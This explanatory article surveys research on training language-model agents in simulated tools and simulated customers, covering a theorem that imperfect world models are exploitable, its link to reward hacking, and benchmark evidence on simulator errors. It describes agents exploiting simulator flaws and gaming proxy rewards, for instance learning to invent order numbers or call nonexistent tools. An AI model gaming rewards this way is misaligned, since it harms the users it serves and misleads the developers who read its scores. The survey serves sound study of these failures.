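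At any policy, the gradient of the real reward is the direction of policy change that increases real reward fastest, and the simulated reward has its own gradient. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy will raise one reward and lower the other.

This can happen even when the simulator is right about whether each habit is good or bad. Suppose a shop agent can check orders more often or apologize more often. In reality, a small increase in checking adds 3 units of reward, and an equal increase in apologizing adds 1. In the simulator, these values are swapped. If the agent checks less and apologizes more by the same small amount, it gains 2 units in simulation and loses 2 in reality. The policies before and after this change form an exploitable pair.

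The remaining possibility is that the arrows point the same way at every policy in some small region. The paper rules this out for non-equivalent models by showing that the expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. The values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere. If the arrows agree throughout the region, they therefore agree for all policies. The two models must then rank every pair of policies the same way, which would make them equivalent, and the theorem excludes equivalent models.

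The result holds even if the set includes only policies within a small margin of the best one, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. Exploitation is therefore not limited to bad policies that sensible training would never produce.

A neural network doesn't strictly satisfy the open-set condition, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible conversations and can't adjust its behavior in each one independently. But the first half of the argument still holds: if the gradients of the real and simulated rewards point in different directions at even one setting of the weights, a small change to the weights can raise one reward and lower the other. With billions of weights, the two gradients are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

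### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

This definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the environment fixed and compares two reward functions, the true one and an imperfect substitute, or *proxy*. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the first two rooms is safe, because a worse set of rooms never scores higher on it than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the first room is hackable, because cleaning that room alone scores higher than cleaning the other two.

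Skalse and colleagues proved that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions are hackable on a policy set that contains an open set. The theorem on world models matches this result, but it needed a new proof. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy reaches them. Changing the reward function changes only the rewards in this sum, whereas changing the transition model changes how often the policy reaches all later states and actions, so the effects multiply from step to step.

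The two problems also differ when the list of policies is finite. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues showed that a non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that can't be hacked always exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needed. The newer paper shows by counterexample that transition models have no such guarantee. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the counterexample has no non-equivalent models to choose from. One of its three policies earns a reward at every step, one earns a reward in only one of two states, and one never earns a reward. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order.

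Exploiting a simulator's errors can always be redescribed as reward hacking. If a simulator ranks two policies wrongly, some faulty reward function would rank them the same way in the real environment. For example, a simulated database that accepts invented order numbers has the same effect on the ranking as a reward function that gives points for inventing them. The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a reply includes an apology, and each policy has its own fixed rate of apologizing, whatever the situation. Errors about what happens next then can't change which policy scores higher. A perfect simulation of the shop would therefore not protect the agent from a reward function that gives too many points for apologies. The agent also wouldn't be fully protected from a faulty simulation by a perfect reward function, which would be scoring events that could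 not have happened.

### How far ahead an imperfect model can be trusted

Many reversals are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance, ε. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if π beats π′ by more than ε in one and π′ beats π by more than ε in the other. The paper then works out how long a task can be before such a reversal becomes possible.

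The answer depends on the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which measures how many steps of future reward matter under the discount factor γ. For γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and for γ = 0.99 it is 100. It also depends on the model's error, δ. For a given state and action, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states, and δ is the largest such error over all states and actions. It ranges from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that completely disagree somewhere. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the *safe horizon* is

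H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Whenever the effective horizon is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

The proof starts from a known limit on how much a policy's total reward can differ between the two models. If h is the effective horizon, the limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Suppose that π is better by more than ε in reality and π′ is better by more than ε in simulation. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

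[J_T(π) − J_T′(π)] + [J_T′(π′) − J_T(π′)] > 2ε.

Each bracket compares one policy's reward in the two models, so neither can exceed B. Their sum can exceed 2ε only if B is greater than ε. The safe horizon H is the value of h at which B equals ε.

When the tolerance ε is 1, the most reward an agent can earn in one step, the term (1 − ε)² disappears and the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error δ of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon H of 11 steps. Planning ten times further beyond the first step, for a horizon of 101 steps, requires one hundredth of that error, or 0.0001.

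The requirement is this steep partly because the tolerance is fixed. An agent can earn up to 11 units of reward over 11 steps and up to 101 over 101 steps, so a tolerance of 1 falls from about 9% of the maximum to about 1%. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the maximum (B = 0.1h), the horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ).

| Error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 unit | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of maximum reward |
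| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 112 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1,112 steps |

With a proportional tolerance, the error must be about a tenth as large for a task about ten times as long. This is still demanding, but much less so than the first calculation suggests.

A simple example shows that the bound cannot be improved. An agent earns 1 unit per step until it falls into a dead end, where it earns nothing. In reality, action A is safe and action B leads to the dead end 1% of the time. The simulator swaps the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A earns 11 units in reality and always choosing B earns 10, while in the simulator these scores are reversed. The simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones by only 0.01 at each step, but an agent that maximizes its score in the simulator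 learns the wrong policy.

Most errors are not arranged in such a harmful way. The paper also examines a small environment with three states and a single parameter that sets how often the agent chooses one of two actions. With γ = 0.9, a world model with an error of 0.64 produced a reversal of 4.35 units. Another with a larger error, 0.81, produced a reversal of only 0.66 units, and one with an error of 0.14 produced none. The theorem's upper bounds for these three cases were 8.52, 8.79 and 5.58 units. The damage therefore depends on where the errors are as well as how large they are.

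### From small environments to language-model simulators

The theorem is hard to apply to a language model because δ is the largest error over all states and actions. In the earlier database example, when the agent enters an invented order number, the real database always returns an error message and the simulator always returns an order, so δ is 1. With a tolerance of 1 unit, the safe horizon falls to 2 steps, even if the simulator makes no other errors.

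Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure a simulator's errors on the new kinds of calls that an agent might learn to make in training. A developer might test a simulator against 10,000 recorded tool calls and find that 99% of its responses were right. But the recorded calls probably came from agents that were using the tools sensibly, so the result would reveal little about the simulator's accuracy on calls those agents never made.

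The same definition also counts harmless differences as errors. If a simulator reports rain in Seattle on a dry day, its error for that call is close to 1, even though an agent can still learn from it how to use a weather tool. Two database responses that describe the same order in different words also count as disagreeing completely. To get a useful value of δ, a developer would have to treat responses as equal whenever they have the same consequences for the task, and deciding which ones do is much of the difficulty. For language models, the theorem is more useful for explaining how errors accumulate than for calculating a safe number of steps.

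The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent, whereas a shop agent can't see the customer's intentions or the whole database. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves such problems to future work. If the reward depended only on the transcript, treating the entire conversation so far as the state would make everything relevant visible. But almost every conversation is unique after a few turns, so no test could measure the error in more than a tiny fraction of these states. The theorem also assumes that the reward function is the same in simulation and reality. In a system like that of Tang and colleagues, where a language model also does the scoring, scoring errors add to the errors in the environment.

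Many language-model agents receive a single score at the end of a task. If the simulator's error is at most δ per step, we can pair a simulated run with a real one so that they match at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent's success rates in the two settings then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N over N steps. For δ = 0.01, that is about 10 percentage points after 10 steps and 26 after 30. If the simulator is equally accurate at each step, a conversation in which the agent looks up an order and issues a refund is therefore much safer to simulate than a long software project.

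Language-model agents also influence their simulators differently from the VizDoom controller. They usually can't read the simulator's internal memory, which should make its weaknesses harder to find, but they do write part of it. A simulated database's only record of the shop may be the transcript, so an agent that writes "as we confirmed, the parcel arrived yesterday" adds this claim to the same text that contains the order. The simulator may then produce a matching delivery record, whereas a real database would return the stored delivery date whatever the agent had written.

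### Whether training finds the reversal

The theorems establish that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. For the shop agent that could check orders or apologize, gradient ascent in the simulator would increase both habits, adding three units of apologizing for each unit of checking. In reality, the unit of checking is worth 3 and the three units of apologizing are worth 1 each, so the agent improves by 6 even though the simulator wrongly rewards apologizing more than checking. A small training step does harm only if the real and simulated gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, whereas exploitable policies exist at any angle greater than zero.

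Problems start when the agent can no longer increase both habits. If replies have a maximum length, for instance, more apologies may leave less room for checks. The agent then scores higher in the simulator by replacing checks with apologies, and its performance in reality falls. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier experiments on reward hacking, where the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. So an agent that improves in reality early in training may still get worse later.

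Experiments confirm that harmful reversals are common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in several environments, and reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Training with Sun and colleagues' search engine, which a language model simulated, did agents little harm when they moved to real search, even though the simulator surely differed from Google in many ways.

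In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked directly for model exploitation and found little. Their method plans with a world model at every step. A policy proposes five action sequences, and the method adjusts each one in the direction that the world model predicts will raise the reward. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the actual result, and plans again. Because this procedure searches for actions with high predicted rewards, it could easily find actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

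They compared predicted with actual rewards on Acrobot Swingup, in which an agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, across three training runs with ten episodes each. The differences were small, which they take as a sign that the policy may not be exploiting the model. This version of the method had no penalty for uncertainty, so such a penalty can't explain the result. They suggest that the agent avoided exploitation because it looked only 15 steps ahead and because replanning after each action helped to correct errors.

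This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one task, on which the agent averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points. That was the best result among the seven methods compared, but a stronger policy might have reached states where the model was less accurate. Spieler and Behnke also found that planning further ahead made performance worse in some environments, possibly because of errors in the world model. For comparison, they used an earlier planning method called TD-MPC2. On Dog Run, a harder task in which a simulated dog has to run, TD-MPC2 overestimated future rewards early in training and underestimated them later. With a successor to TD-MPC2, episodes with larger errors in such estimates tended to earn less reward.

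The world model in the Acrobot test had another advantage over the VizDoom model. It kept learning from the current policy's actions in the actual task, so its data included new situations that the policy reached. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the VizDoom model once, on random play, and left it unchanged while the controller improved. An agent that trains entirely with a fixed language-model simulator is closer to the VizDoom case. It may go through thousands of conversations without receiving a single response from a real database or customer that could expose an error.

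## Simulated tools and software that get the facts wrong

A simulated shop usually has no database, so the language model must infer the shop's current state from the transcript each time the agent calls a tool. Some simulators see only part of the transcript. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, gives its simulator a shortened history of recent calls. If the agent cancelled an order and that call has dropped out of the history, the simulator has no record of the cancellation.

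The simulator also has to supply information it wasn't given. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, instruct their simulator to reuse results from a reference conversation where it can and to generate reasonable ones where it can't. In their example, an agent requests a customer profile that the reference conversation doesn't contain. The model notes in its reasoning that the profile is missing and then writes a complete one, including a street address, a date of birth and a credit card.

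*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists three typical faults of language-model simulators. A simulator may invent a result. It may contradict itself within one reply, for instance by listing items at $20 and $30 but a refund total of $60. Or it may forget a change, so that an order cancelled at step 3 is active again at step 12. Forgetting is hard to avoid when a change leaves no trace in the text. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file in a terminal. The command may print nothing, but the simulator has to infer that a later attempt to open the file should fail.

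Simulators also invent results even when they have all the information they need. In one *EnvSimBench* case, the prompt listed a task as "in progress" and the agent marked it as completed, which the real software accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error saying the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that the task couldn't be found. In another case, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings made more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three other models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75 degrees. Software often performs such checks, but the tool's code gave no grounds for rejecting the calls. An agent trained on these replies would learn to avoid actions that work.

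### How often the simulated state is wrong

To measure these faults, *EnvSimBench* started from 191 environments written as ordinary programs. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini used their tools for up to 30 steps each, while software recorded the stored data before and after every call. The benchmark consists of 400 of these steps, from 167 environments. For each step, a model receives the data before the call, the call and the tool's source code. It has to write the tool's output and list every change to the data.

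The benchmark scores the two parts separately. *Feedback match* requires an output identical to the real tool's. *State match* requires that applying the listed changes to the old data gives exactly the data that the real call produced. Of the 400 calls, 100 change nothing because they either fail or only look something up. The other 300 make between one and twelve changes each.

All seven models in the test got the state right for 99–100% of the calls that changed nothing. For calls that changed something, they got it right much less often, from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23% for Qwen3.5-397B. Five models did much better on feedback, matching the real output for 64–82% of these calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 matched it for only 12% and 21%, largely because they left out the field names that the real tool puts around the message.

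The paper later added a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the range of state match across the seven models.

| Changes made by the call | Original benchmark | Larger set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
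| 7–12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

The partial recovery in the last row of the original benchmark comes mostly from repetitive operations. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar makes ten changes that all follow one pattern. Calls that need several unrelated updates are harder. When a call should have created a new record, such as a log entry, the models left it out in 68–79% of the failures with three or more changes. In a call that returned borrowed equipment, four models from different companies all gave the equipment the same plausible status, which appeared nowhere in the tool's code.

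Many of these errors would be invisible to an agent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the paper reports that 50–64% of the wrong states after three or more changes came with exactly the right feedback, though its more detailed breakdown implies about three-quarters for GLM-5. In the shop, a simulator might correctly report a refund but not mark the order as refunded. An agent that checks the order later would see no refund and might issue a second one. That would be sensible given the simulated record, but the same habit could cost a real shop money.

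### How far to trust these figures

Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. One call that verifies a one-time password changes five fields, including the time of verification. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five and got four values right, but it failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. No model could have predicted the exact time without running the code. For six of the models, such values appear in 23–28% of the failures on calls that make three or more changes. Even if all those failures were otherwise correct and counted as successes, these models would get only 30–42% of such calls right, so these values explain only part of the problem.

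The mix of calls is also artificial. Half the calls in the original benchmark make three to six changes, whereas an agent in a shop might spend most of its time looking things up. The overall state match of 33–42% is therefore not an estimate of how often a simulator errs in an ordinary rollout. The benchmark also has only four to six calls for some numbers of changes, although the larger set confirms the overall decline.

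The main results come from models answering without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2's state match for calls that changed something rose from 10% to 19%, but the best model still reached only 25%. Newer models also had trouble when Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash as simulators of seven kinds of software. Another model graded their outputs from 0 to 100, and with only a standard prompt, the two simulators averaged 70 and 69.

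Specialized training helps somewhat. *EnvSimBench* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on 6,230 recorded calls from environments outside the test. Its overall state match was 45.3%, versus 42.3% for the best large model. Its advantage over the large model came from calls that made one to four changes, and it was right on only 2% of calls that made five. A version trained only on calls that changed something had a higher state match, 47.5%, but never gave the right feedback for calls that failed or changed nothing.

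The small model also replaced several large ones in a system that builds program-based environments. The number of environments that passed the system's quality check rose from 191 to 204, and costs fell by over 90%. However, the check overlaps with the small model's training data, and the paper didn't test whether agents trained with this simulator perform better.

### Drift in long rollouts

*EnvSimBench* restores the true state before every call, so a mistake can't affect the next step. In training, the simulator predicts each reply from a history that includes its earlier replies, including any mistakes. Long and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory, by letting an agent complete tasks in a simulator and then repeating its actions in the original software.

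| Benchmark and simulator | Success in the original software | Success in simulation | Success when the simulated actions were replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, model with recorded evidence and a state record | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, model with recorded evidence and a state record | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

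In one ALFWorld task, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with the command "put". The game doesn't support this command and left the box in the agent's inventory. The prompted simulator reported that the box was in its new place, and its later replies were consistent with that mistake. The agent completed the task in the simulation, which no longer matched the real game.

Replay is a harsh test because a fixed list of actions can't adapt when one of them fails. The same agent succeeded 93% of the time when the game could respond to it, so the 3% in replay doesn't mean it was incapable of the task. Long and colleagues didn't train the agent in these simulators, but doing so would reinforce a command that doesn't work in the real game.

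Fine-tuning can make a simulator much more stable. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment. On ALFWorld, these simulators predicted the exact next observation more than 99% of the time, compared with 35–65% for larger models given only instructions. For the Qwen2.5-7B simulator, the success rate on replay averaged 96% of the rate in the original software on ALFWorld, 91% on SciWorld, and 67% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with over a million products.

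Most individual errors on WebShop must have been harmless. The simulator's predictions were exactly right 79% of the time. If errors were independent, about 90% of ten-step runs would contain at least one, but replay failed far less often than that. A wrong product in the search results often makes no difference unless the agent buys it. Errors in search results were still the main cause of failed replays. When the simulation started from real results, the replay ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

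Drift also depends on how the agent behaves. The simulators in *From Word to World* learned from runs by GPT-4o. On SciWorld, the replay ratio was 90% for GPT-4o but 70% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which took more actions unlike those in GPT-4o's runs. In a smaller experiment, replacing some of the GPT-4o runs with runs by three other agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 49% to 81% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 87% to 75%.

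Reinforcement learning causes a similar shift because the agent's behavior changes while its simulator may stay the same. The agent explores calls unlike the recorded ones, which leads to the hallucination drift described earlier. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe keeping a free-form simulator faithful during such exploration as an open problem.

### Why DreamGym and Simia still produced better agents

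Despite these error rates, several systems have improved agents' performance in the original software by training them in simulation. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamGym, which fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on recorded interactions to act as the environment. Another language model first adds an explanation to each recording of why the action led to the result. The simulator learns to write such an explanation before it predicts the next observation.

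At each step, the simulator receives the task, the history and the most similar examples from a store of past interactions. The store starts with real recordings and grows as the agent trains. The simulator also decides whether the agent has succeeded and gives a reward of 1 at the end for success and 0 otherwise. For websites, it writes a short list of the relevant page elements instead of the page's full code, which leaves it fewer details to get wrong. It also writes variations on tasks that the agent completes only some of the time.

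The table shows success rates for an agent that also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. "Original software" means the benchmark's own program. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites.

| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating recorded runs | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO in the original software | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
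| GRPO in DreamGym, then in the original software | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop, DreamGym nearly matched training that used 80,000 interactions with the original software. On ALFWorld, it did no better than imitation. On WebArena-Lite, it clearly outperformed training on the benchmark's websites, but that was a weak baseline because the researchers could run only four copies of the websites at once and the benchmark sometimes scored attempts wrongly. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30% on this benchmark, but its results table shows 9–15% for agents trained in DreamGym.

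DreamGym's agents also benefited indirectly from real data, because the simulator learned from 3,600 recorded runs on WebShop, 5,200 on ALFWorld and 4,800 on WebArena. Removing the simulator's written explanations lowered the trained agent's success on WebShop from 63.9% to 55.8%, and removing its store of examples lowered it to 59.2%. Fewer recordings or a smaller simulator also produced weaker agents, although those trained with a simulator based on Llama-3.2-3B still reached about 55% on WebShop.

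Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves in reality. The bound takes the improvement in simulation and subtracts one penalty for large changes to the policy and another for the simulator's errors. The second penalty is

2 · [ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γ · R_max · ε_P/(1 − γ)²].

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any state and action, ε_P is the largest error in the transition probabilities, and R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, no reward error and a transition error of 0.01, the penalty is 3.6. The total reward for a DreamGym task is at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the transition error is below about 0.003. The paper says that both errors can be very small in practice but gives no figures, so the evidence for DreamGym is its benchmark results rather than the theorem.

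Simia, a system by Li, Inan and colleagues, has one version for imitation learning and one for reinforcement learning. In the imitation version, GPT-5 or o4-mini reads a real example conversation and writes every part of a new one. Software then discards conversations with tool calls it can't parse or tools that don't exist, but it doesn't check whether the invented tool responses are right. The researchers expanded about 5,000 example conversations into 90,000 this way. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, Qwen3-8B averaged 23.8% before training, 35.7% after training on the original examples, and 49.3% after training on the generated ones.

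Much of this gain may come from the agent's half of the conversations. The models that wrote the conversations score 63–68% on the same tasks, so the smaller model was copying better agents. Training on 15,000 conversations written by GPT-5 led to a score of 40.2% on retail tasks, compared with 28.7% for the same number written by o4-mini, while the two sets led to similar scores on most other benchmarks. This comparison can't show whether GPT-5 was a better simulator or just a better agent to copy.

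In Simia's reinforcement-learning version, o4-mini responds to each tool call and decides at the end whether the agent has succeeded. The researchers compared this with training in the original software of OfficeBench, a benchmark for work across applications such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and used single-application tasks.

| Qwen2.5-7B on OfficeBench | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
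| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After training in the original software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After training in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the feedback. In one example, the original software returned a fixed error message, whereas the simulator's message identified a clash between an event and a lunch break, which the agent then corrected. Less realistic feedback can therefore be more useful for training. But the percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make simulation's advantage about two tasks in one and three in the other. The simulator's prompt also included the data that each task used, which helped it. On τ²-Bench, where the researchers did not compare simulation with real training, reinforcement learning in simulation raised Qwen3-8B's average from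 49.3% to 51.0%.

### What better scores leave unmeasured

Agents can improve in an unfaithful simulator because, as Tang and colleagues argue, many useful lessons don't depend on its facts being right. Qwen2.5-7B initially completed only 11% of τ²-Bench's retail tasks, so it had much to learn about choosing tools and following store rules. Simia's simulator was told to return an error for any badly formatted call, and an agent can learn correct formatting from that even if every customer record is fictional. A false response that affects good and bad attempts equally also cancels out under GRPO. Simia's 64 steps of reinforcement learning may have ended before the agent strayed far from the behavior it had learned by imitation. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments don't show how much each one contributed.

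A higher benchmark score also reveals little about behavior the benchmark doesn't test. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on synthetic tool-use tasks and tested it every 100 steps. The model's reward on held-out tasks rose steadily, but so did its tendency to call nonexistent or irrelevant tools when it had no suitable one. The experiment doesn't show that simulator errors caused this, but a developer who tracked only the reward would have missed it.

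Average scores can also hide unreliable behavior. Simia's 32-billion-parameter agent completed 61.7% of τ²-Bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 38.6% on all three attempts. xLAM-2-70B, a larger agent trained on other data, completed a similar 63.2% on a single attempt but 46.5% on all three. Simia's agent was more consistent than xLAM-2-70B on airline tasks, so the retail result isn't evidence that simulated training generally makes agents unreliable.

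Few experiments trace a particular tool error into a trained agent's behavior. *EnvSimBench* identifies errors but trains no agents on them, and Long and colleagues replay the actions of an untrained agent. DreamGym's comparisons show that a worse simulator produces a less successful agent, but they do not identify which errors were responsible or what the agent learned from them. Egashira and colleagues introduced specific faults and observed the resulting habits, but the faults were in a program that checked answers, not in simulated tools.

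A similar experiment with tools would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a shop that runs on ordinary code and make one copy whose database returns an order for any order number, even a made-up one. They could train identical agents in the two shops and count how often each one invents an order number in the original shop. They could also vary how often the fault occurs to find out how common an error has to be before an agent learns to rely on it.

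## Simulated users and what agents learn from them

To measure a simulated user's bias, researchers have to give people the same tasks and compare the conversations, because they can't check a simulated customer against real code as they can a simulated database. Two 2026 studies did this with τ-bench, and both found that language models playing customers were unusually polite. Other researchers have trained agents with simulated users and then tested them with a different simulator or with people.

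### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares how 451 people in the United States and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. Three separate groups of people covered the full set of tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

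The paper sums up the comparison in a likeness score from 0 to 100, which averages six parts. Four concern how customers talk: their style, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to problems. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares the ratings that customers give afterwards. If a habit appears at rate M among simulated customers and rate H among people, its score is

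100 · 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal rates score 100, and a habit that only one side shows scores 0. The table applies this formula to some of GPT-4o's habits.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| contain polite words | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| are three words or shorter | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

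The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall likeness score of 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 reacted to problems much as people did (88 out of 100) but wrote very differently (45, compared with 87 for people). More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, except within the GPT family.

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order the purifier was in. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. An agent trained only with simulated customers like this one would have little need to learn how to get missing information from people, which is the flaw in the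 shop agent that never asked for an order number.

To get more realistic behavior, the researchers also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became slightly rarer. The overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Correcting one habit can evidently make others worse, though this was one prompt for one model, and a better prompt might work.

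Simulated customers also rate the agent more generously than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's resemblance to a human and by 18% for its overall performance. If a developer used these ratings as rewards, GRPO would cancel out a uniform increase, but the ratings might be too similar to separate good attempts from bad ones.

### Whether simulated customers are too easy

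The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, and the paper says that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. It did worse than with people when paired with four simulators trained specifically to imitate people or play characters. The paper attributes this to the simulators' difficulty in following the task's instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes the same weakness in simulators fine-tuned on human conversations, which sound natural but often don't pursue their assigned goal.

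Newer models may inflate success rates further when they play the customer. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82.4–84.4% for a GPT-5.5 agent with three leading models as customers. It reports 63.6% with human customers, the same figure as the earlier study gave for GPT-5.2. If that figure comes from the earlier study's conversations, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer.

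In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reached a more mixed conclusion. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference of nearly 9 percentage points unrelated to the agent's ability.

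They then compared a GPT-4o customer with people in four countries on 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent failed in all five simulated runs to those it completed in all five, which fixes the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. The table shows results for people aged 18 to 34, with about 40 participants in each group. The calibration error is the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers, averaged over the six levels.

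| Customers aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

With about 27 conversations per group at each level, chance alone would produce a calibration error of around 5 points, so small differences between groups mean little. The difference between the two American dialects is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The Standard American English speakers were White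 and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

For American participants as a whole, the simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. With real participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. How the researchers chose the tasks explains part of the first result. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail it in five straight runs about one time in six, so some of the tasks it always failed in simulation were probably easier than they looked. Selection doesn't explain the second result as easily, but that result rests on only three tasks.

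The two studies therefore differ on whether simulated customers are too easy in general. One reason is that Seshadri and colleagues compared people with only one simulator, GPT-4o, which also did fairly well in the other study, where its calibration error was 9.6 points, little more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. The highest success rates in that other study must have come from other simulators. The results also depend on which people are included. GPT-4o's customers were about right on average for speakers of Standard American English, because errors in opposite directions canceled out, but more than 10 points too easy for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's simulated score, because the error depends on the simulator, the task and the customer.

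Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, while the customer alone was at fault in 40% and 62%, respectively. People misunderstood instructions or carried them out only partly, and an agent that trains with simulated customers gets less practice at noticing such mistakes. Some developers now make their simulated users harder to deal with. Li and colleagues describe training systems that use vague, emotional or persona-driven simulated users. One of these systems rewrites precise requests as vague ones so that the agent learns when to ask a clarifying question.

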